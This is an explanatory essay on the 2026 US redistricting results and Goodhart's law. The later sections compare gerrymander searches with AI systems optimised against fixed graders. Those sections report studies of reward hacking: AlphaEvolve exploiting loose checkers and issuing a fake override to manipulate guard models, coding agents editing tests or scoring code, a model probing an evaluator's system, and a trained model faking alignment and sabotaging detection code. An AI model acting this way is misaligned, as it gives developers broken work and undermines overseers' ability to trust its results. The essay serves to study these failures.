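*Why Republican redistricting flopped* (Cameron, 2026) lists nine districts that Republicans had redrawn in their favour and that the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan forecaster, rated as toss-ups or as leaning or likely Democratic. Republicans lost all nine. Some races were close, including three in Florida that Democrats won with 51% to 52% of the vote. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, North Carolina's legislature had redrawn the state's 1st District to raise Trump's winning margin there from 3 points to 12. The Democrat still won the seat by 49.6% to 47.2%.

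The swing varied by place. Texas Republicans had redrawn three heavily Latino districts in the Rio Grande Valley, where voters had moved toward Trump in 2024. Before the election, analysts at Brookings warned that these voters might already have moved back. They cited a state Senate special election in Tarrant County where, by one estimate, the Republican won 21% of the Latino vote, compared with Trump's 47% in 2024. Turnout was only 15%, so the comparison was loose, but the warning proved right. In November Democrats won all three districts, including one held by a Republican, Monica De La Cruz. *How Texas Republicans’ 2025 congressional gerrymander fell short* (Birenbaum, 2026) reports that the man who redrew the map said the aim was to make the targeted seats "winnable under the right circumstances".

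De La Cruz's defeat may have had another cause that a predicted seat count leaves out. Her new district had the same share of Trump-inclined voters as the old one, but about three in five of its voting-age residents were new to her. An incumbent can lose a personal following when a district is redrawn, even if its partisan makeup stays the same. But Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, still won in a redrawn district where about two-thirds of the voting-age residents were new to him.

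California's map came closest to its forecast, but voters swung toward the Democrats, so the result gives little evidence of how the map would perform in a bad year for them.

### Did the maps backfire?

A map can miss its target and still help the party that drew it, so calling a map a dummymander requires estimating what would have happened under the old lines.

*Texas Republicans’ gerrymander backfires as Democrats gain ground in U.S. House delegation* (Hammann and Birenbaum, 2026) compared the result with the seats Republicans already had, and by that standard the party lost ground. *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (Rakich, 2026) instead estimated that Republicans won several more seats nationwide than they would have under the 2024 maps. The new lines helped them in Florida and in Texas, where they won 24 of the 38 seats with 47%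 of the vote. According to *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (Political Wire, 2026), *The New York Times* found only one state where the effort seemed to have backfired, "if only barely".

That state was North Carolina, where the legislature drew a map meant to give Republicans 11 of 14 seats. Six days after the election, Democrats led in 10. But much of this probably has little to do with the latest redrawing. In *How North Carolina Democrats flipped several House seats in historically GOP districts*, Wagner (2026) traces the flipped seats to districts that the legislature had redrawn to favour Republicans in 2023. Rakich calls the state's map only "maybe a dummymander".

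Sean Trende, who drew Utah's Map C for Republican legislators, also rejects the label for Florida, Alabama and Tennessee. In Tennessee, Republicans gained the Memphis seat but probably lost one that would have been safe under the old lines, for no net change. In *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*, Trende (2026) explains why all such comparisons are uncertain. Under the old maps, incumbents would have faced familiar voters and perhaps different challengers. The Supreme Court's *Callais* ruling may also have raised Black turnout in some states.

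The estimates still deserve more weight than a simple count of seats before and after, which doesn't separate the effect of the maps from the national swing. On the best reading of the evidence, the Republican maps fell far short of their forecasts but, taken together, did not backfire.

### What one election can settle

The 2026 results show that a district with 54% support in one presidential election is not safe in every later year, but they do not show that drawing such districts was a bad decision. One national swing contributed to the losses in Texas, Florida and Ohio, so they are not independent tests. In the invented state, the bold map is better on average if a bad swing comes in one election out of five, even though it wins nothing in that election. Maps drawn in 2025 could also remain in use in 2028 and 2030, and they may produce the seats their designers expected if the swings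 are smaller in those years.

There is better evidence that mapmakers and forecasters relied too much on a single past election. Before the vote, Rodden showed in *Did Mid-Decade Redistricting Make Congressional Districts Less Competitive?* how much the choice of election data matters. Judged only by the 2024 presidential vote, the new maps cut the number of competitive districts from two to none in Texas and from five to one in Florida. Under Rodden's approach, which did not depend on that vote alone, the number rose from two to four in both states. Some of the risk was therefore visible in advance, but even four competitive seats in Texas would not suggest how far the state's voters were about to move.

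### A fixed formula with a moving link to the goal

The formula behind the forecasts stayed the same between 2025 and 2026, and Trump still carries 30 of Texas's new districts based on the 2024 votes. But the accuracy of that count as a prediction of Republican seats changed.

Ratliff and colleagues gamed a score when they found lopsided maps with good mean-median differences. The gap between the score and fairness was there from the start, and anyone could have found it by searching with the same votes. In Texas, by contrast, the gap between predicted and actual seats widened after the legislature had adopted the map. Nobody was trying to widen it, and it hurt the party that had relied on the prediction.

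Optimisation can still make such a change more damaging. A program that counts every district above 50% as one seat scores 51% and 56% the same, so a search for the most seats may well end with a map full of narrow wins. Mapmakers can guard against this by requiring larger margins, scoring each map with several past elections, or simulating swings of different sizes. These precautions usually reduce the number of predicted seats, and they protect only against the kinds of shift the mapmaker included. For example, a map can pass a test with a uniform five-point swing and still fail if one group of voters moves by fifteen points.

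## What map searches share with AI systems trained on a fixed grader

A search for an extreme map has four parts: a set of candidates, a fixed grader that scores them, a goal that the grader only approximates, and a procedure for finding candidates that score well. Some AI systems have the same parts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that looks for mathematical objects by rewriting programs. In each round, a language model edits some of the better programs found so far. An evaluator, usually written by the user, runs the new programs and scores each one, and the highest scorers go into the next round. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes this loop in terms of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some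 of its actions. In this description, an edit is an action and the score is the reward.

| | Map search | AlphaEvolve | Coding model in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Lawful maps of a state | Programs that look for a mathematical object | Programs the model might write |
| Fixed grader | A fairness score with a limit | The user's evaluator | A set of software tests |
| Goal | A map that does not unduly favour a party | A valid object, better than any known | Software that works |
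| Search | Short bursts | Repeated editing and selection | Training that makes rewarded outputs more likely |

The grader's role differs between the first two columns. A mapmaker wants seats and only needs the fairness score to stay within the limit, while AlphaEvolve tries to raise the score its grader gives. Software tests work more like a limit, because a program that passes them all earns full reward even if it doesn't do what it was meant to do.

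Other researchers have already connected the gaming of public targets with failures in AI. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) presents a classification meant for both fields. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) discusses recommendation algorithms alongside English hospitals that had to meet a target for emergency waiting times. Official figures showed 90% of patients seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been. Neither paper is about districting. The matches below between particular maps and ideas from AI research are inferences from combining the two literatures, not findings from either.

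### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, several central banks tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had moved in step with it. In most cases the relationship broke down once the measure became a target. The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975, and Goodhart's law is now the general principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people aim for it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, a regulator has a goal G but can observe only a measure M, and allows every option with M at or above a threshold c. A legal limit on a fairness score works the same way. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which relying on M can go wrong.

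In the regressional form, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so picking the highest M also picks options with lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In districting, a mapmaker who picks the map with the most predicted seats will tend to get one that suits the quirks of the past election used for the prediction. If predicted seats follow a bell curve and half of their variance is error, a map predicted to win six seats more than average should win about three more. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure. It may explain part of the Republican shortfall in 2026, but the national swing was so large that its effect is hard to separate from this one.

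In the extremal form, the measure works in the ordinary range but fails at the extremes. Predicted seat counts are a good example because they count every narrow win as certain. This causes little error on an ordinary map but a lot on one that a search has filled with narrow wins.

The causal form occurs when the regulator's action changes the relationship. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a builder uses wind measurements to place windmills, but the windmills slow the wind. Redrawing a district can similarly change how its residents vote by separating an incumbent from voters who knew them, as may have happened to Monica De La Cruz in Texas.

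In the adversarial form, someone else with a different goal knows the measure and exploits it. Ratliff and colleagues found lopsided maps within the limits on their scores, which shows what such a mapmaker could do. Brubach and colleagues modelled another example, insincere voting, in which a party changes the votes a court would use to calculate the measure. A better formula would help against the lopsided maps, while using several past elections would help against the insincere votes. This difference in remedies supports a complaint in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful.

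None of the four forms fits Utah well. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation destroying a relationship between the measure and the goal. At least if the goal was to prevent maps that unduly favour Republicans, Utah's partisan bias test had no such relationship to destroy, because it rejected nearly every map with a Democratic seat from the start. There is also no sign that anyone ran a search. The adversarial form assumes that one party sets the measure and another exploits it, but in Utah the legislature both chose the test and adopted the map.

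### How much selection?

One way to measure how strongly someone has selected a map is to ask how rare its result would be without any selection. If a fraction p of the neutral maps would have done as well, the selection amounts to

log₂(1/p) bits.

Each bit of selection halves the set of candidates. In Jowei Chen's ensemble for Utah, 7 of the 10,000 maps were all-Republican, so selecting one takes log₂(10,000/7), or about 10.5 bits. The figure depends heavily on the baseline ensemble. About 40% of the maps in Trende's first ensemble were all-Republican, so selecting one takes 1.3 bits there and only 0.9 in the ALARM ensemble.

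AI developers often use best-of-n sampling, in which they sample several answers from a model and keep the one a grader scores highest. The usual measure of its effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is given here in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The formula takes only a few steps to derive. Let u be a candidate's rank as a fraction, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For one random candidate, every value of u is equally likely. For the best of n, the probability density is n × u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the selected candidates:

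ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u).

That average is −1/n, so the shift is

ln n − (n − 1)/n nats.

For n = 10,000, the shift is 8.2 nats, or about 11.8 bits. For a mapmaker who draws 20 maps and keeps the favourite, it is about 2 nats, or 3 bits. The formula assumes that no two candidates tie. Ties make the shift smaller, and they are common in districting because many maps give a party the same number of seats.

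A guided search can select much more strongly than the number of candidates suggests. Keeping the best of 100,000 random maps gives at most about 15 bits of selection. In Louisiana, short bursts totaling 100,000 steps found maps with more than 28 majority-Black districts. By the bell-curve estimate, about one in 30 trillion neutral maps has 28 such districts, which corresponds to about 45 bits. The search got that far because each burst started from the best map from the previous burst. AlphaEvolve also builds on its earlier results, so the number of programs it tries is a poor measure of how strongly it has selected.

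These figures let us compare how far two searches have moved from their starting points, but not how much harm they do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on how often there are very large gaps between the measure and the goal. When the gaps have a long-tailed distribution, optimising the measure further can make the true outcome worse, rather than just no longer improving it. Two searches that each apply ten bits of selection may therefore do very different amounts of harm.

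Districting scores also differ in how much harm they allow. A limit on the efficiency gap caps a party's seat share no matter how many maps a mapmaker searches, but a limit on the mean-median difference does not.

### Two definitions of a hackable proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. J₁ is a policy's average reward under one reward function and J₂ its average under another, such as the proxy and the true goal. The two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

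J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is hackable if it and the goal rank even one pair of outcomes in opposite orders. Suppose a robot should clean three rooms that matter equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy instead rewards only two of the rooms, it is unhackable, because it never prefers a worse result.

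Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are allowed, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does or gives every policy the same value. The proof is simplest when a policy may toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between two plans. Suppose the proxy and the goal never disagree, and consider the weighted mixtures of the best and worst policies. Any other policy has the same proxy value as some mixture and the same goal value as some mixture. If these two mixtures were different, a mixture between them would beat the policy on one measure and lose to it on the other, which contradicts the assumption. They must therefore be the same, so the proxy and the goal rank all policies alike.

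A safe districting score is still possible despite this result, because a state has a finite number of maps, and Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies always exist for finite sets of policies. One for maps is easy to construct. If the goal is to keep a party's seat count down, a rule can reject every map that gives the party more than a set number of seats. As long as the rule and the goal count seats using the same votes, the rule never prefers a map that gives the party more seats.

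In Texas, the mean-median difference is hackable when used as a numerical score, because some of the maps that DeFord and colleagues drew are more lopsided than others but score better. It is less clear whether the 8% limit is hackable. Every map the search found for the Democrats satisfied it, so it comes close to giving every map the same mark. A grader that does this counts as unhackable because it never scores a worse candidate above a better one, but it can still be useless.

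Whether Utah's partisan bias test was hackable depends on the goal. Judge Gibson asked whether a party's advantage exceeded what neutral criteria and geography would produce. By that standard, Map C was worse than Map 1, but Map C passed the test and Map 1 failed it, so the test was hackable. If the goal is equal seats for equal votes, as the legislature argued, these two maps don't show that the test was hackable.

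Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose an alternative in *Correlated Proxies*. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this alternative as less strict. Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour. A reward counts as a proxy only if its correlation r with the true reward is positive under that policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

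Laidlaw and colleagues used five test settings, including a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is to shorten total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with shorter commutes under normal driving. When the cars were trained on speed alone, they blocked the highway's on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward, in thousands, was −2.28 under the base policy and −57.38 after this training. It was −1.15 when the researchers also penalised the cars for reaching situations that were rare under the base policy. In all five settings, training on the proxy alone led to a worse result than the base policy.

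A neutral baseline can stand in for the base policy. Among Chen's 10,000 maps for Utah, the correlation between passing the partisan bias test and having a Democratic seat is about −0.68. If the goal is a map like those that neutral criteria produce, which nearly always have a Democratic seat, this negative correlation means the test does not qualify as a proxy. Calling its result reward hacking would wrongly suggest that the test was a good measure before maps were optimized for it.

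In Texas, the mean-median difference is so weakly related to seats that it barely qualifies as a proxy either. The efficiency gap does qualify, because it generally rises and falls with the seat count on ordinary maps. The searches still found lopsided maps within its limit, and the most extreme of them may be worse than the neutral baseline. But Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hacking fits Texas only loosely, because it concerns a policy optimised for the proxy, while the mapmaker is maximising seats and only has to keep the score within its limit.

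Their main theorem also shows why strong selection is risky even with a good proxy. Measuring both gains in standard deviations under the base policy,

gain in the goal ≥ (1/r) × [gain in the proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Here χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. Keeping only the best fraction p of the candidates gives χ² = 1/p − 1. If the correlation is strong, r = 0.9, and the proxy follows a bell curve, keeping the best half raises the proxy by about 0.8 standard deviations, and the theorem guarantees that the goal improves by at least 0.4. Keeping the best 7 in 10,000 raises the proxy by about 3.5, but the term to subtract is about 16.5, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. The goal may still improve, but a correlation measured on ordinary candidates is no longer enough to guarantee it.

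### Loose checkers in mathematics

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the setup instead of finding genuine solutions.

One source of trouble was a checker that tested a condition at a limited number of points when the condition had to hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative but the checker tests it at only a thousand points, a function that dips below zero between those points will pass. A search that gains from such dips will tend to find them. Rounding errors can also create loopholes. For one problem, the researchers compared a fast checker using ordinary computer arithmetic with a slower, more reliable one using exact fractions.

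The researchers closed some loopholes in advance. In a search for sets of points that form no convex polygon with a given number of sides, rounding errors could cause mistakes when points were almost in line. The evaluator therefore gave the worst possible score to any set with two points too close together or a triangle that was too thin. This resembles rejecting a map that breaks a population rule, except that the researchers excluded some valid sets to be sure of excluding the doubtful ones.

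An exact checker can still test too few cases. For a problem about covering a square grid with rectangles, Georgiev and colleagues asked for a program that worked on grids of every size but scored it only on perfect-square sizes. AlphaEvolve found the best possible tiling for all of those sizes. The program whose results they show for other sizes did well on some and badly on others. A districting score that uses one past election has a similar weakness.

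The most elaborate exploit involved a logic puzzle. A program could put two yes-or-no questions to three guards, who followed different rules about telling the truth, before choosing one of three doors with prizes of $0, $100 and $110. Small, cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the models misunderstood the complicated questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then tried to manipulate the guards, and eventually its program announced a fake system override that ordered them to tell the truth. This earned the full $110 every time, though the program no longer solved the puzzle.

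These examples show that a search can find a loophole even when nobody has asked it to defeat the checker, but they do not show how common such exploits are.

One safeguard is to check the final result more strictly than the search did. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search for a better bound on how fast computers can multiply large matrices. The search used ordinary arithmetic. A separate program then recalculated everything in exact fractions and rounded each logarithm so that the rounding could not make the bound look better than it was. This check would have exposed any rounding error that the search had exploited.

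### Coding models that pass tests without doing the task

Studies of coding agents, which are language models that write and run software, provide more systematic evidence. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested three commercial agents on programming problems and found that all three sometimes gamed the tests, even on the 145 problems with unambiguous instructions. Models that solved more problems generally gamed fewer. According to the paper, this may not be real progress, because the gaming may have moved to harder tasks.

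*SpecBench* (2026) measures the problem with two sets of tests. The agent receives a written description of the software and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. A hidden set checks whether the features work together, as they would have to in real use. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but a smaller share of the hidden ones. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code. *SpecBench* treats the gap as a measure of reward hacking, but the gap isn't enough to diagnose it, because an agent that honestly tries to build the software but makes mistakes in combining features would produce one too. The danger to someone relying on the visible tests is similar in both cases.

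Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, separated cheating from honest mistakes by including in each programming problem a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

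When Vaid put agents in teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to one sentence in which the teams were told that their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members without it, and with no earlier work to look at, cheated in 4 of 68. Mapmakers likewise know exactly what they need to achieve when the limit on a fairness score is published, although they have their own motive for aiming at it.

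After agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. The results varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the models' ranking may depend on the setting. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task contained a faulty test, so the rates do not measure how often agents cheat in everyday work.

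The models in this study were already trained, and their behaviour could not change their weights. The study therefore shows what behaviour a fixed grader can encourage during use, but it does not show how training on one changes a model.

### Searching for the worst output a grader accepts

The lesson from districting is to look for the worst output a grader will accept before relying on that grader. For a fairness score, this is the most lopsided map within the limit, and for a set of software tests, it is the least useful program that passes them all.

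If the tests are fixed and known, a program can pass them all by looking up the expected answer to each one and doing nothing else. Anyone who can read the tests can therefore game them as easily as the mean-median difference. Hidden tests help because the program's writer cannot copy answers they have not seen. Fairness scores for maps lack this protection because both the formula and the past votes are public.

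To run the check, a developer needs a second measure that is closer to the goal than the grader is. Ratliff and colleagues used the seat count. A developer could use hidden tests, exact arithmetic or careful reading by a programmer, and then search for outputs that pass the grader but do as badly as possible on the second measure. The search can be simple. Applying Utah's partisan bias test to ordinary simulated maps was enough to reveal the test's problem, and a developer could likewise start by sampling ordinary outputs from a model and inspecting those that pass.

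Some work on automated graders comes close to this. Thomas and Uminsky report that at least 22 American states were using essay-grading software that relied mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. Computer programs generated gibberish full of sophisticated words, and its good scores directly showed how bad an essay the software would accept.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 defects in the checker for a set of coding tasks. They included 24 false negatives, where the checker rejected work it should have passed, and 2 false positives. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. One defect came from three criteria that required success on at least 90% of cases. With 13 circuit designs to check, 12 successes earned full marks, so a circuit with a proven error passed. The paper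 concludes that percentage tolerances suit numerical agreement but not criteria where a single failure proves that the work is wrong. The audit covered errors found while building and using the checker, and did not search for the worst output it would accept.

Another common suggestion is to use several graders at once. Thomas and Uminsky recommend this, along with using qualitative accounts and involving the people the decisions affect. But the best legislative maps the searches found for Pennsylvania's Democrats passed all four scores. An additional grader helps only if it rejects bad outputs that the others accept, which a developer can check by repeating the search with all the graders in place.

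A search that finds nothing alarming is only weak evidence that a grader is safe, just as a failed search for an extreme map does not prove that none exists. The evidence also covers only searches of about the same strength. If a developer checks a grader by examining the highest-scoring of 100 samples and then trains a model against it for millions of steps, the training may reach outputs that the check had almost no chance of finding.

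## Where AI training signals differ from a districting score

Anyone who calculates a map's efficiency gap from the same votes gets the same result. The formula stays the same throughout a search, and nothing about the map can change it. Few AI training signals have all of these properties, so only some of the methods for checking a fairness score also work for them.

### A score that is only an estimate

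Nobody has a formula for a good summary or sound advice, so to train a model on such tasks, developers often show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then train a second neural network, a learned reward model, to predict those choices, and use its predictions as the reward. The efficiency gap may be a poor measure of fairness, but it can be calculated exactly. A reward model can also mispredict what people would have chosen, most likely when an answer is unlike the ones it learned from. A language model trained to get a higher score tends to drift towards such answers.

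Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and used 90% of the labels to train other, mostly much smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

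At first the gold score rose along with the proxy score. Later it fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern known as overoptimisation. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, the results fit

gold score = d × (α − β × d),

and for reinforcement learning they fit

gold score = d × (α − β × log d),

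where α and β depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers. The gold score is back to zero at 16 nats. By then, the best of 24 million answers by the proxy is no better than an answer picked at random.

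Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both gave better gold scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the language model made almost no difference to the gap between the two scores. But the experiment shows how one network's scores depart from those of another network of the same design, and they may depart from people's judgments differently.

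Later studies found similar declines in quite different setups, including training methods that learn directly from people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences serve as a stand-in for the ground truth. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

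Other developers reward a model for meeting a written list of criteria, or rubric. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions reached its best gold score, 31.2%, on an unfamiliar set of questions at around step 240. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between the two widened from 29 points to 44, which implies that the gold score fell only to about 28%. In science, however, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The declines were largest on questions unlike those in training.

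Training can also do harm almost from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a model that answered legal questions. On 320 questions kept out of training, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The answers also grew by an average of 86 words and gained citations and legal jargon.

A reward that isn't a neural network can also produce such a split. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that searched for information and answered questions. Its reward included points for searching, citations that looked well grounded and correct formatting, all of which the agent could earn without answering correctly. The reward was around 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A law that sets limits on several fairness scores is stricter in this respect, because a map cannot make up for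 failing one limit by doing well on another.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the decline "remarkably consistent" across methods and model sizes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) correctly objects that an imperfect proxy need not produce any particular pattern. A reward model that scores every answer exactly five points too high still ranks them correctly, so picking the highest-scoring one does no harm. The paper cites work from 2025 that also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. Papers on reward hacking also tend to describe runs that went wrong, so their examples are weak evidence of how common such runs are.

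A developer therefore cannot take a safe stopping point from somebody else's curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law even for how the result depends on the amount of comparison data. The developer has to check the trained model against something closer to the goal, as Ratliff and colleagues checked their maps against the seat count. They could count the seats on every map with almost no effort. For open-ended answers, the nearest equivalent is usually careful human judgement, which the reward model was meant to reduce the need for.

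### Graders with patterned errors

Random error alone, the regressional form of Goodhart's law, would not explain why quality falls. If the true score and the error both follow bell curves, answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average. The gold score fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, so the proxies must have had another kind of error.

Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous because training can exploit them repeatedly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A model trained against it can raise its score by apologising. The same thing can happen when a program rewrites a model's instructions without changing the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case where rewritten instructions raised the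 measured quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had started to copy the expected wording but was no more precise at finding defects.

The mean-median difference also has a systematic error, but DeFord and Veomett could work out its extent with algebra. No one can derive a reward model's bias toward apologies from the design of its neural network, so developers have to find it by looking at which responses the model scores highly.

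They can then correct the reward model, or keep updating it during training. The method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives the reward model information about the language model's internal activity, so that it can adapt as the language model changes. This makes any one flaw harder to exploit for long. It also makes auditing harder, because finding bad answers that one version of the reward model accepts may reveal little about what a later version accepts. Anyone can recalculate a map's score later, but an auditor of a changing reward model needs a saved copy of each version and the answers it scored.

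Human graders can also make systematic errors. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, suggests in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that even without an automatic score, a model might learn to convince its judge that an answer is good instead of doing what the developer wanted.

### Agents that can reach their own tests

A map only assigns precincts to districts, so it can't change the election returns used to score it. A coding agent runs commands on a computer that may also hold its tests, so it may be able to change them. METR found in 2025 that several companies' models sometimes changed the tests or scoring code, or looked up stored answers, instead of solving the problem. OpenAI's o3 did this kind of thing in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks and in about 30% of runs on a second set.

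METR thinks this may be because the agent could read the entire scoring program in the second set, though those tasks may also have been harder. When METR added instructions not to cheat on one task, o3 still planned to cheat in most attempts. When asked afterwards, it often acknowledged that its plan went against what the user wanted. So unclear instructions do not explain all of these cases.

Newer models still cheat. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, over 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if runs with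 cheating are left out. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must break into a simulated system while staying within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat. The rate was 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. AISI suspects that training methods matter a great deal.

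In one case, a mistake in AISI's setup made a task impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation system by running code on an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

METR also examined the most capable internal models of four companies, as its *Progress Report* (2026) describes. On the hardest tasks, 16% of the apparently successful runs involved cheating, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. This figure is not comparable with AISI's rates, which are shares of all runs. Neither source's figures measure grader tampering alone, since AISI, for example, also counts searching the internet for a solution. Both sets of figures come from tests of finished models, which earn no reward for a good result. METR reads such behaviour as a sign of what training had rewarded earlier.

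In districting, only people can interfere with the scoring. Utah's legislature wrote the tests its own map had to pass, and in the model by Brubach and colleagues, a party changes the votes that will go into the formula. An outsider can still recalculate any map's score from the public record. An AI developer can get some of the same protection by storing the tests where the agent can't access them and running the agent's finished program on a clean machine.

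### Habits that outlast the task

A short-burst search that finds an extreme map for Texas does not change the search program. If someone then runs the program on Ohio with no partisan goal, it will be no more likely to produce a gerrymander than before. Training does change an AI model, and what the model learns on one task can affect its behaviour on others.

Anthropic studied how far this can go in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published in November 2025. The researchers started with a model that had completed only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. They taught it about ways to cheat on coding tests, through either additional documents or its instructions. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where those cheats would work.

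The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims, none of which the coding tests had ever rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training with chat-style questions made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training was effective, and so was preventing the cheating in the first place. Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats with permission does not learn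 to break rules in general.

The study shows that a flaw in a code grader can affect a model's behaviour on things unrelated to code. It doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary training, because the researchers taught the model the cheats and picked tasks vulnerable to them. Inoculation prompting also doesn't stop the model from gaming its tests, which remains a problem for a developer who wants working software.

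Researchers are now trying to measure which parts of training make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a mathematical framework for this and tests it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. Redistricting doesn't need anything similar, because an auditor can check the whole map that the election will use. An auditor who has checked a thousand of a model's answers still has to ask what the model will do on a different task.

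### What happens when training penalises the visible sign

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Google has described a case in which a reward penalty for such signs reached a model's written reasoning by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

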